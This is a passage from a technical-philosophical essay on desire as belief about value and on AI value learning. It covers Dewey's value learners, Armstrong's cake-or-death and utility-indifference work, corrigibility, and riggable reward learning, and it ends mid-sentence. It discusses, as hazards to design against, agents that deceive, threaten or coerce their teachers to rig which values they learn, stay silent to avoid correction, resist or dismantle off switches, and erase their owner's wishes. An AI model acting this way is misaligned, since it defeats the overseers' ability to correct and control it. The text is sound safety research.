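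Hájek and Pettit don't think this is decisive. If the mother and daughter both assume that they are "isomorphically minded", then a difference in their attitudes means that at least one of them started from the wrong information or made a mistake in forming her attitudes. That gives them a reason to argue. Similarly, if one person said "my watch shows nine" and another said "mine shows ten", both statements could be true, but the two people would still want to know whose watch was wrong.

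The answer is more convincing for "right". If two people value the same things but have different credences, each may be correct about what is right by her own credences. Their different credences still suggest that one has information the other lacks.

The comparison with watches raises a problem for "good". A watch can be wrong because there is a correct time. If the mother's attitudes can also be wrong, there is presumably something she would approve of if she had formed them properly. Whether a phone call is good in that sense doesn't depend on what she or her daughter approves of now. If an anti-Humean takes "good" to mean this, Å is again a fixed proposition, and the nurse can write a note about it. Hájek and Pettit could instead treat the shared standard as something speakers assume, not as part of what they say. But then their thesis doesn't connect desires to beliefs about the standard,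 which may be the beliefs that matter most in an argument about value.

### Worlds that change level

In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson also conclude that goodness propositions must change their content. Unlike Hájek and Pettit, who accept Lewis's proof and look for a way around it, they reject the proof because it relies on Invariance. They reject Invariance because they follow Jeffrey in giving tautologies a constant desirability, normally zero. They then run into a problem with Broome's formula, V(A) = Σᵢ i · P(Gᵢ | A).

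1. Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's, so the two sides must always be equal.
2. When an agent learns A, the desirability of A goes to zero, because A is no longer news.
3. If the agent learns by conditionalization, its credences given A stay the same when it learns A. So if the Gᵢ are fixed propositions, the right-hand side doesn't change.

The formula can't hold both before and after the agent learns A unless A already had a desirability of zero. To fix this, Bradley and Stefánsson define "the world is good to degree i" as the set of worlds that the agent *currently* values at i, rather than as a fixed set. A world can then change level when the agent learns something.

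In the example of the evenings that the robot graded 0, 5 or 10, a call had a desirability of 6.8 and no call had 6.4. If the two are equally likely, the tautology has a desirability of 6.6, so we subtract 6.6 from every desirability to set the tautology's to zero. Once the robot learns that the daughter has phoned, the tautology would have a desirability of 6.8 on the original scale, so we subtract 6.8 instead.

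| | Credence given a call | Level before learning of the call | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evenings | 0.48 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Middling evenings | 0.40 | -1.6 | -1.8 |
| Worst evenings | 0.12 | -6.6 | -6.8 |
| Desirability of a call | | 0.2 | 0 |

The credences given a call are the same before and after, but the level of every evening has dropped by 0.2. Broome's formula gives 0.2 with the old levels and 0 with the new ones, as Jeffrey's convention requires. The order of the evenings and the differences between their levels stay the same.

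Bradley and Stefánsson's own example is less helpful. Someone thinks it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election, but changes her mind after hearing the party's leader explain its policies. They say that a Liberal Democrat victory now has a better place among the levels of goodness. But they also describe her as more confident that, if the party wins, the actual world will be one of the better ones in which it wins. This added confidence is enough to make a victory more desirable even if every world stays at its old level. Only the convention about tautologies requires the worlds to change level.

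The repaired thesis is also very easy to satisfy. Even the robot that valued each evening at 10 minus its goodness satisfies it. Bradley and Stefánsson wouldn't mind this, because they want a thesis that follows from decision theory and that both Humeans and anti-Humeans can accept. They suggest that an anti-Humean can add that changes in beliefs about value often explain why the levels change. But the formula doesn't support that addition, which is the part a Humean would dispute.

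### Generalized Desire-as-Belief

Bradley and Stefánsson criticize Hájek and Pettit for keeping only two levels of goodness, which they think the case of the drowning friends rules out. They then take the step that Broome refused to take. With Åᵢ as the proposition that A is good to degree i, their *generalized Desire-as-Belief* is the thesis that for any rational agent

V(A) = Σᵢ i · P(Åᵢ)

Unlike Broome's formula, this one contains ordinary beliefs about A. The two formulas agree if P(Åᵢ) = P(Gᵢ | A), the equation that Lewis's reasoning about conditionals seemed to rule out. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the triviality proofs apply only to propositions with fixed contents.

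In the proof about the evening being a 10, we calculated the robot's present credence in Å₁₀ by averaging the credences it would have after learning whether the evening was a 10. This works only if Å₁₀ is the same proposition throughout. Suppose "a call would be good to degree 10" expresses a different proposition once the robot learns that the evening isn't a 10. Then the robot's new credence of 0 is in the new proposition, and its present credence in the old one can still be 0.48, as the equation requires.

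This blocks the proof, but the change of scale in the last table wouldn't be enough to make the generalized thesis true. That is an inference from the formulas, and Bradley and Stefánsson don't discuss it as an objection. If a reminder in the nurse's note example is good either to degree 1 or to degree 0, then after the note the robot's average for how good a reminder would be is 0.75, but the desirability of a reminder is still 0.6. To bring the tautology back to zero, we would subtract the same number from both, so they would still differ by 0.15. Closing the gap would require something like excluding the daughter's working evenings again. Believers in objective goodness might accept new numbers for the same ordering of worlds, but a change like that would alter whether a reminder would have been good on a particular evening.

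The thesis is true without any such adjustment if "A is good to degree i" means "I now desire A to degree i". A robot that can inspect its own desires is then certain, before and after the note, that a reminder is good to degree 0.6. But this belief is only about a desire the robot already has, so it can't explain why the robot has it.

### The cost for a designer

Neither paper discusses artificial agents, so any implication for a designer is again an inference. If a robot's "good" means "whatever matches my present attitudes", it cannot learn from any evidence that those attitudes are mistaken.

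Suppose the owner scolds such a robot for overriding one of her instructions. A scolding could make the original robot less sure of what matters, because its belief about what matters was about something other than its own desires. The new robot can learn that it has annoyed her, and it may care about that if it already wants her to be content. It can also discover that it was wrong about what it desires. But it can't treat the scolding as evidence that it desires the wrong things, because its desires are the standard for what is good. If a programming error reversed all its desires, that standard would be reversed too, and the robot would find nothing wrong with its new desires.

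Not every view on which value terms are indexical has this problem. If "right" means whatever maximizes expected goodness according to the robot's own credences, the robot can still discover that it was wrong about what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson's change of scale is also harmless, because it doesn't change the robot's choices.

A designer could also make "good" depend on the owner's attitudes instead of the robot's. The robot could then be wrong about what is good. But what the owner would approve of doesn't change when the robot reads a note, so the goodness proposition would stay fixed and Lewis's proof would apply again. The designer could keep that meaning of "good" only by replacing the simple equation with something like Broome's average.

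## An agent unsure which utility function is correct

A designer who wants a robot to average over what might be good has to decide which possibilities to include and what would make one of them right. Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, gave an early formal treatment in *Learning what to value* (2011). He proposed an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single goal. The probability of each depends on the agent's *interaction history*, the record of everything it has observed and done. According to *Value learners and wireheading*, a forum essay on the design, the agent considers each way its history might continue, scores that future by the utility functions that would then be probable, and takes the action with the best average score.

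According to *Value learning*, a short encyclopedia entry, Dewey was arguing against the simple use of reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner tries to maximize a reward signal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains how a value learner differs from a reinforcement learner with the example of an owner who says "friendly" whenever her machine does something she likes. A reinforcement learner might care about hearing the word, and would gain by tricking her into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about. Tricking her would only make the evidence less reliable, and a value learner might even do things it didn't expect her to call friendly.

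### The value-loading formula

A later note credited to Dewey replaces histories with possible worlds and calls the method *value loading*. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains the rule term by term. As Armstrong (2012), in *Cake, or death!*, gives it, the agent takes the action a for which this sum is highest:

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

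P(w | e, a) is the agent's credence that w is the actual world, given its evidence e and the supposition that it takes action a. A world includes the whole future, so it includes the agent's own later actions, which depend on what the agent will then think is good. Dewey compares this to chess, where the value of a move depends on the moves you make after it. The calculation eventually ends, but it may be so long that the agent has to guess its own future behaviour.

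The number u(w) is how valuable world w is according to candidate utility function u. C(u) is the proposition that u is the correct utility function, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that it is correct if w is the actual world. Suppose a robot trusts its programmers completely. A candidate that ranks cake above death then has probability 1 of being correct in a world where they have said that cake is better than death, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. The designer has to specify these probabilities, which determine how the agent learns what to value.

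Like Jeffrey's formula, this one treats an action as evidence. A reader of Dewey's note pointed out that if a disease made its victims unable to punch themselves in the face, the agent would have a reason to punch itself, because doing so would be evidence that it was healthy. A designer who wants to avoid this result can use causal weights instead and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

We can apply the formula to the robot in the hall. The evenings have the same scores as before on the wellbeing and wishes candidates. We assume for now that nothing about the evening is evidence for either candidate, so in every world the wellbeing candidate has a 0.6 probability of being correct and the wishes candidate 0.4.

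| The evening | Wellbeing candidate | Wishes candidate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, tablets taken | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Call, tablets not taken | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| No call, tablets taken | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No call, tablets not taken | 0 | 10 | 4 |

With the same chances as before that the owner takes her tablets, a call has a desirability of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and no call has a desirability of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Broome's formula gave the same two numbers. The call isn't the robot's own action, but the same calculation works for any proposition.

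### Why the numbers match Broome's

The match is no accident, because the value-loading formula is a case of Desire-as-Expectation.

1. For each world w, let g(w) be the inner sum, Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w). This is the average of the candidates' utilities for w, weighted by their probability of being correct there.
2. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the actual world is one for which g(w) = i.
3. Group together the worlds that have the same level. The formula becomes V(a) = Σᵢ i · P(Gᵢ | a), where P is the agent's credence after learning e.

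The levels in the table are 2, 4, 8 and 10. The same evenings had levels of 0, 5 and 10 before because the earlier worlds included the fact about what matters. An evening with a call and tablets was then two possible worlds, one at level 10 where wellbeing matters more and one at level 5 where wishes do. Here it is a single world at level 8.

Someone who believes in objective goodness may find level 8 hard to accept, since neither candidate utility function assigns the evening an 8. They can divide each world into several, one for each candidate that might be correct there, and score each new world by its own candidate. This leaves all the desirabilities unchanged. The resulting agent is the robot described earlier, whose designer stored a number for every pair of factual and evaluative states.

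Dewey's agent can therefore learn by conditionalization, even from the nurse's note, without breaking the link between its desires and its beliefs about value.

### One fixed utility function

More fundamentally, the same reader of Dewey's note objected that the inner sum depends only on w, so "it's really just a complicatedly-written utility function". On this view the agent has a single utility function, g, which never changes and which it isn't uncertain about.

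The owner's scolding illustrates the reader's point. With the earlier numbers, the wellbeing candidate has a probability of about 0.43 in worlds where she scolds the robot and about 0.69 in worlds where she doesn't, so an evening with a call and tablets is at level 7.1 if she scolds it and 8.5 if she doesn't. Before the robot knows whether she will scold it, its average for such an evening is 8. Once she has scolded it, the average drops to 7.1.

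The robot has valued evenings that include a scolding at 7.1 all along. It appears to value evenings like this one less now only because it has learned that this one includes a scolding.

The 2011 version, which uses histories, works the same way. *Value learners and wireheading* notes that if an agent's utility already depends on its history, letting the utility function change with the history "just gives you back a utility function". In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky makes this point part of his account of what an uncertain utility function is. He gives the example of an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and at 10 if he didn't. If the agent could instead have a pudding worth 9 either way, it would have a reason to read up on the assassination before choosing. The agent is unsure whether Oswald shot Kennedy, but how much it would value the cake in each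 case is already settled.

The probability that a utility function u is correct could be conditioned on the agent's evidence e as well as the world w, written P(C(u) | w, e), so that evidence could affect it. This makes no difference if w is a complete world, because a complete world includes the agent's evidence. If w leaves some evidence out, the agent's values for worlds change as it learns, and it can then have reasons to avoid learning.

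This agent fits the Humean view. It has a single permanent desire, roughly that the world should score well on whichever utility function is correct, and learning changes only its beliefs about how to satisfy that desire. It resembles the household robot with the permanent goal of doing whatever matters most. Bostrom describes his own version of Dewey's agent in these terms, writing that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal" (quoted in Petersen 2020, *Machines learning values*).

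Petersen traces the idea back to Aristotle and Hume, and sets out an argument that no agent of any kind could learn a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake:

1. Not every change in an agent is learning. A blow to the head might improve your goals, but you wouldn't have learned anything. Learning corrects an error.
2. An error is a failure to meet some standard.
3. So if an agent corrects a supposedly final goal, it must be using a further standard, and meeting that standard was its final goal all along.

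For example, the chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen more than its knights, but it never had to learn to value winning, and it will sacrifice the queen to win.

Petersen allows that machines can learn values, because a final goal can be so vague that working out what it involves deserves to count as learning it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's goal is to realize whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, can be read as replacing the goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer, or as finding out what would achieve the happiness he had always wanted. Petersen is content to say that Scrooge learned a final value either way. He also suggests that an agent could adjust its goals and beliefs to fit each other, with neither taking priority, but he then allows that the best overall fit would be such an agent's real,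 fixed goal.

An anti-Humean could fairly object to that last step that if any regular way of revising goals counts as a further goal, then it is true by definition that agents never learn final goals. May made a similar objection when he refused to count a mere disposition to pass from one state to another as a desire. But the objection has less force in the case of Dewey's agent. Its designer wrote a permanent goal into the formula, separately from the credences, so nobody has to read one into the agent's behaviour.

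The designer could also have put a minus sign in front of the quantity the agent maximizes. The agent would then have the same credences about which utility function is correct, but it would try to make the world score as badly as possible. Bostrom (2012) defends the possibility of such agents in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He thinks the Humean view supports the thesis, but that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

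By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning, so an anti-Humean can accept everything he says and still insist that the agent with the minus sign is irrational. The value-loading formula doesn't refute that claim. But a designer using the formula doesn't need the anti-Humean to be right, because the designer supplies the desire.

### Cake or death

*Cake, or death!*, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, describes an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each of two candidate utility functions. Under one, each cake it gives someone is worth 1, and under the other, each death it causes is worth 1. The agent can produce either one cake or three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is better without losing any utility, and the answer will remove all its uncertainty about which function is correct.

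The agent should ask the programmer which utility function is correct, but in an early version of value loading it wouldn't. When judging a possible future w, that version weighted each candidate u by P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the agent's present evidence and the action it was considering. It should have used P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct given that future. The agent didn't know what the programmer would say, so both candidates kept a weight of 0.5 even in futures where the programmer had answered.

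| Course of events | Value with weights from evidence and action | Value with weights from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears "cake", makes one cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks, hears "death", causes three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| Doesn't ask, causes three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the weights in the middle column, asking is worth 1, the average of 0.5 and 1.5. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it asked and heard "cake", it would make a cake that it would then value at 1 but now values at only 0.5. By its current values, its better-informed future self would give up an outcome worth 1.5 for one worth 0.5.

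*Value learners and wireheading* has a gentler example. A drone is bringing you a sandwich and doesn't know whether you are at home or at work, though it could find out with a little effort. Its current mixture of a "home" utility function and a "work" utility function rates both destinations equally, so it sees no benefit in finding out, even though doing so would let it get the sandwich to you.

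In the right-hand column, which candidate is correct depends on the world. In a world where the programmer has said "cake", the cake candidate is correct, and the agent takes this into account before it asks. Asking is then worth 2, the average of 1 and 3, so the agent asks.

We should expect this from a rational agent, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the result also requires that the agent's acts don't affect the facts it is uncertain about.

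The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose the agent still assigns 0.5 to each candidate but has worked out that its programmer will say "cake" if asked. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If the agent doesn't ask, the programmer gives no answer, and the designer has left both candidates at 0.5 for that case, so three deaths are worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask and causes three deaths, even though it knows what the programmer would have said.

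The error is similar to the earlier one but harder to see. At first, correctness depended directly on the agent's evidence and action. Now it depends on the world, but only on whether anyone has given an answer, which the agent controls. So the agent can still stay silent to keep the death candidate from being ruled out.

### Correctness that the agent can't expect to change

Armstrong's repair is to require that for every candidate u and every action a, including doing nothing,

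Expectation of P(C(u)), given a = P(C(u))

In other words, no action may predictably change how probable it is that a candidate is correct. He calls this "conservation of expected correctness".

The agent that could predict its programmer's answer violates the condition. If it asks, the probability of the cake candidate is certain to rise to 1, and if it doesn't ask, the probability stays at 0.5. The condition requires the probability to be 1 before the agent asks anything. Three deaths are then worth 0 and a cake is worth 1 whether or not the agent asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

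The condition still allows agents to learn. When the agent had no idea what the programmer would say, asking was equally likely to move the probability of the cake candidate to 1 or to 0. The average of these is 0.5, the same as the probability before asking.

Ordinary beliefs obey a rule of the same form, often called conservation of expected evidence. Your credence in a claim must equal the average of the credences you might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. If you are certain that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you of something, you should be convinced today. The robot's credence that wellbeing matters more obeys the rule. It expected a scolding with probability 0.35, and its credence would be 0.43 after a scolding and 0.69 otherwise, so its credence beforehand should be 0.35 × 0.43 + 0.65 × 0.69 ≈ 0.6, as it was.

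For an ordinary belief, the rule follows from the probability axioms and conditionalization, so the designer doesn't have to add it. It can fail for a value learner because the designer writes P(C(u) | w) by hand, and can write it so that "u is correct" has no definite probability until the agent has chosen what to do. *Cake, or death!* notes that the rule is equivalent to requiring a well-defined prior probability that u is correct, whatever the agent does. An agent that satisfies it can treat uncertainty about which utility function is correct much like uncertainty about whether it will rain.

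One of the post's readers thought the problem was the definition of a world. In decision theory, a possible world can specify both what happens and what would happen under each strategy the agent might choose. The world in which nobody asks then divides into two, one where the programmer would have said "cake" and one where the programmer would have said "death". An agent that can predict the answer knows which of these it is in. This seems a better diagnosis than the equation alone, because it shows that correctness should depend on the programmer's disposition to give a particular answer, which exists before anyone asks and which asking only reveals.

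Later work supports the worry that the equation is not enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "unriggable" if it satisfies a condition of this kind, and "uninfluenceable" if the environment alone determines which reward function is correct. The paper shows that agents can still manipulate some unriggable processes.

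London and Mohseni impose a similar condition on agents who refine their values by reflection. Their agents may change their minds, but can't expect in advance to change them in any particular direction. Reflection can still be worth the time. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either fight over it or divide it, and at first neither of them prefers either option. After some thought, they notice that the arborist wants the fruit for its seeds and the baker wants the rind for its zest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dividing the orange was at first worth 5 to each of them, the average of one division worth 7 and another worth 3. Telling the two divisions apart leaves the average at 5, but lets them choose the one worth 7.

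London and Mohseni think that refining one's values in this way involves more than learning facts. They may be right, but the example doesn't rule out a Humean description, since the arborist presumably cared about propagating rare plants from the start. They also say that their results concern commitments an agent already endorses and comes to specify more precisely. This is close to Petersen's view of Scrooge.

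### What would make a candidate correct

Conservation restricts how the probability of C(u) can change, but it doesn't specify whether "correct" means that the utility function is true or that humans believe it. Dewey's note lists the meaning of C(u) among the unsolved problems. Armstrong mentions that some moral realists would see no need for C, because they think we can work out what is valuable directly from what the world is like.

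*Superintelligence 21* lists several proposals from Bostrom's book for what the correct values are. Yudkowsky proposes that they are whatever people refer to by words such as "good". The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes that they are what a particular simulated human would report as her values if she had an enormous amount of computing power to think with. A third proposal, which Bostrom calls the "Hail Mary", is that they are the values of some other AI elsewhere in the universe. The criterion that designers have developed furthest is human preferences.

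The agent's reasons for action depend on what makes a candidate utility function correct. If a candidate is correct *because* the programmers say so, the agent can make death valuable by getting them to say "death". If it is correct because of what is written in Bostrom's envelope, the programmers' remarks are only evidence about the envelope, and the agent would gain nothing by bullying them into saying something else.

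A reader of *Superintelligence 21* doubted that a machine could tell friendliness apart from the signal used to teach it. If an owner teaches by shouting "Friendly!", the reader argued, her shouting makes something a positive example, so the machine could produce more positive examples by torturing her until she shouts. Another reader replied that shouting makes something a *training* example but doesn't make it an instance of what the machine should identify. The reply works if the machine already represents friendliness as something separate from the shouting. The first reader still has a point, since data in which the two always go together couldn't teach a machine to separate them, so the designer has to build that distinction into P(C(u) | w).

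The fact that makes one candidate utility function correct might exist but be impossible to discover. Yudkowsky imagines that the correct utility function depends on a quantum coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. An agent that cannot find out how the coin landed will behave from then on as if it had a single, constant utility function, the average of the two candidates. In the cake and death example, it would cause three deaths every time it had the chance.

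There may also be no fact about which utility function is correct. The sources don't work through this case, but the formula leaves a designer with two options. The first is to make the candidates' probabilities add up to 1 in every world anyway. In worlds where no utility function is correct, these numbers are not really credences, because there is no fact for them to be about. The agent behaves as it did with the sealed coin, and its designer's starting weights in effect become its goal.

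The other option is to give every candidate probability 0 in worlds where no candidate is correct. Those worlds then have value 0 whatever happens in them. A robot that is 90% sure that no candidate is correct will act only on the remaining 10%, and will make the same choices as a robot without that doubt. That seems reasonable, as long as the robot can't affect whether there is a correct candidate.

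But suppose a candidate is correct because of something about the owner's wishes, and the robot could remove all her wishes. No candidate would then be correct, and that world would be at level 0, worse than any of the evenings in the robot's table, which are at levels from 2 to 10. Now suppose the designer had subtracted 20 from every score on both candidates. Usually this would not change what the robot did, because all its options would go down by the same amount. Here, however, the evenings would be at levels from -18 to -10 while the world with no correct candidate stayed at 0, so the robot's best option would be to remove its owner's wishes.

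## Agents that can influence what they will come to value

A robot could control what it will value without going as far as removing its owner's wishes, just by choosing its questions carefully. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent might ask certain people certain questions, or wait until they are tired. People react differently to diverting a train so that it kills someone and to pushing someone in front of it, so an agent that generalizes from simple cases could ask about whichever case leads to the values it prefers. At worst, it could threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and supply the answers itself.

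An agent has a reason to do such things because it already has some values while it is learning others. It can predict that its later values will govern its later actions, and some of those actions are better than others by its present values. The designer can't avoid this by giving the agent no values until it has finished learning, because the agent would then have no reason to do anything, including learn.

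Under conservation of expected correctness, no action may predictably change the probability that a candidate utility function is correct. The rule removes some of these incentives, but Armstrong found that others remain.

### Remarks that mix facts and values

In this version of the example, the agent is again split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, but it can produce either three of one or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which it can produce three of, but it will find out before it acts. It will then produce three of that one, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

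Now suppose that a reliable person is about to tell the agent, "The right one is the hard one." Once the agent learns which is hard, it will make one of those, for a value of 1, so it would prefer not to hear the remark. If the person were instead about to say, "The right one is the easy one," the agent would expect a value of 3 and would strongly want to hear it.

Conservation of expected correctness permits both reactions. The remark treats cakes and deaths alike, so each candidate keeps a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent hears it. But the remark does change how value is connected with difficulty. If cakes are easy, hearing it reduces the probability of the cake candidate to 0. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule. For every candidate u, every action a and every fact h,

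Expectation of P(C(u)), given a and h = P(C(u)), given h

Under this rule, when cakes are easy to make, an agent that knows what it would hear must give the cake candidate probability 0, even if it covers its ears. It will make the hard thing either way.

An agent like this has no incentive to avoid learning about values, or to seek out such learning except where knowing more would help it act. A designer might want a new agent to seek it out more actively. Armstrong warns that a built-in preference for learning values would remove this neutrality, because the agent might then avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had already been told.

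Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger rule, and he suspects that the rule is too strong to be useful. It does seem too strong as it stands. Let h be "the agent makes a cake". If the agent asks which candidate is correct and gets a true answer, h shows that the cake candidate is correct, but if it tosses a coin instead of asking, h shows nothing about which candidate is correct. The probability that the cake candidate is correct, given h, therefore depends on whether the agent asks, so the agent breaks the rule even though there is nothing wrong with how it learns. Restricting h to facts that the agent can't affect would deal with this case, and Armstrong allows that some restriction may be necessary.

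### Compensating an agent for a change of values

Armstrong's other method came from thinking about off switches. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person before misbehaving. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that the AI is indifferent to whether the detonation signal gets through.

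The 2015 paper applies the same idea to changes of values. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post on the method, introduces it with an example about charity. You give £10 a day to one charity, and someone wants you to give it to another that you think does a tenth as much good. If they gave £9 to your charity, you would lose nothing by switching. A designer can pay an artificial agent directly in utility. When the agent changes from utility function u to v, its overall utility becomes

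v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

plus any constants left from earlier changes. E(v | change) is the value of v that the agent expected if the change happened, and E(u | no change) is the value of u that it expected if it kept its old function.

Suppose the household robot can decide whether the daughter phones. It now cares only about its owner's wellbeing, on which a call scores 8 and no call scores 4. The owner might tell it to follow her wishes instead, on which a call scores 5 and no call scores 10.

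| How the robot evaluates the change | The owner leaves its goal alone, so it arranges a call | She changes its goal, so it prevents the call |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 8 | 4 |
| By whichever goal it will then have | 8 | 10 |
| By its new goal, with compensation | 8 | 10 − 10 + 8 = 8 |

Without compensation, a robot that judged the future by its present goal would try to stop her from changing that goal, and one that judged by its future goal would try to make her change it. With compensation, the robot has no reason to do either. Once the change has happened, the compensation is a constant of −2, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. The robot values no call at 8 and a call at 3, so it follows her wishes as intended.

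Armstrong proves that an agent of this kind pursues u alone before the change and v alone afterwards. Before the change, the expected value of v − E(v | change) is zero whatever v is and whatever the agent does about it. The agent therefore maximizes only E(u | no change), which it does by pursuing u.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the method to a robot at a concert. The robot hands out wristbands at the door to people who seem old enough to drink, and later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half of those who arrive are old enough, and two times out of three the robot can tell by looking whether someone is. There is a 1% chance that a human checks its decision, corrects any mistake and fines it 1.

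The robot expects about 0.50 per person if it gives bands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives everyone a band. Compensation cancels what it stands to gain at the bar, leaving only the expected fines, which are 1/300 per person if it hands out bands honestly and 1/200 if it gives them to everyone. With compensation, the robot therefore hands out bands honestly, and it still serves drinks to anyone who has one.

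### What indifference costs

The compensated agent gives no weight to what it will value later. Suppose the household robot could get an extra 0.1 of wellbeing by making sure that, after the change, every option would score 0 on its owner's wishes. Both v and the expected v that the formula subtracts would fall to 0, and the total would rise from 8 to 8.1, so the robot would do it. Armstrong accepts that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He says indifference requires this, though it may still be undesirable.

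The agent also plans as if the change will never happen. If the robot can gain 8 on its present goal tonight or 9 tomorrow, it will wait, even if it knows its goal will change at midnight. By morning it has a different goal and no longer wants to do what it was waiting to do.

Indifference also doesn't make an agent helpful. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An indifferent agent won't disable its off switch to protect itself, but it may dismantle the switch for parts. Armstrong cites their paper for the worries that such an agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents without it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could also delete the compensation without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly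 less than the full expected value of the new reward, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep the compensation.

A later article, also titled *utility indifference*, describes a similar formula for a shutdown button and reports that Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in it. According to the article, any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function is suspect, and this one puts a minus sign in front of the function the agent will have after someone presses the button. Armstrong's formula has a minus sign in the same place. The minus sign does no harm while the two terms in v cancel, but if they ever failed to cancel, the agent could gain by making things worse according to v.

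A reader of the forum post objected that this isn't value learning, since it "makes the AI hold still while values are force-fed to it". The post's author replied that the agent accepts changes only from a process that the designer has specified, such as certain conversations with certain people. That answers the worry about saboteurs, but the reader still seems right that this isn't learning. The robot needn't believe that its new goal is better than the old one. Its desires change because a signal arrives, and the compensation only removes its reason to resist.

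### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues returns to agents that are unsure which goal is correct. Here, a *reward function* gives a score to each complete history of what the agent does and observes. A *learning process* assigns a probability to each candidate reward function after each complete history. The agent tries to maximize its expected score on whichever function the process ends up selecting.

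- A process is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment fixes how probable each reward function is, so that the agent learns about rewards only by learning which environment it is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where h is a history and the sum runs over environments μ.
- A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does.
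- A process is *riggable* if the agent can change that average.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker scores 10 on the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor scores only 1 on the doctor reward function.

| What the parents would say | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
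| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns something that was settled before she asked. If her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her career by choosing whom to ask. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, her choice of parent doesn't change the probability of either answer, since each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". But when the parents disagree, nothing settles which answer is correct, because the only thing that could make either one correct is that one of her parents would give it.

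Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent can't expect to move its credences about its environment in a particular direction, so if the environment fixes how probable each reward function is, the agent can't expect to move those probabilities either.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the process rewards the agent if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, its reward function is equally likely to reward a win by white or a win by black, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger rule from 2015 would forbid this process because, for either result of the toss, the swap changes which reward function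 is correct.

There is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same behaviour. In the child's case, if both parents would say "banker", the correct function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. If the parents would disagree, it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. When she hears "banker" from her mother, her father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected function is exactly the banker function.

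The construction preserves the child's behavior, but she ends up giving medicine a negative weight, which nobody meant her to learn. So a process can be formally uninfluenceable and still have a bad rule for matching reward functions to environments.

### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. In the earlier example, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 on both reward functions, the child still asks her mother, because she then gets 10 − 1 = 9 on the banker function, whereas asking her father would get her 1 on the doctor function. Yet on either function, she would get 1 more by asking her father than by asking her mother.

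Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss like this. Suppose every possible outcome of plan A scores higher than every possible outcome of plan B on each candidate function. Then each candidate has a threshold score that A is certain to exceed and B is certain to fall short of. If the process is unriggable, both plans lead to the same average function, and so to the same average threshold. A's expected score is above that average and B's is below it, so the agent won't choose B.

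They also prove that any riggable process would produce a certain loss if we replaced its reward functions with suitable others and left the rest of the process alone. Riggability means that at some point two actions lead to different average functions. The proof picks the replacements so that the scores look like this:

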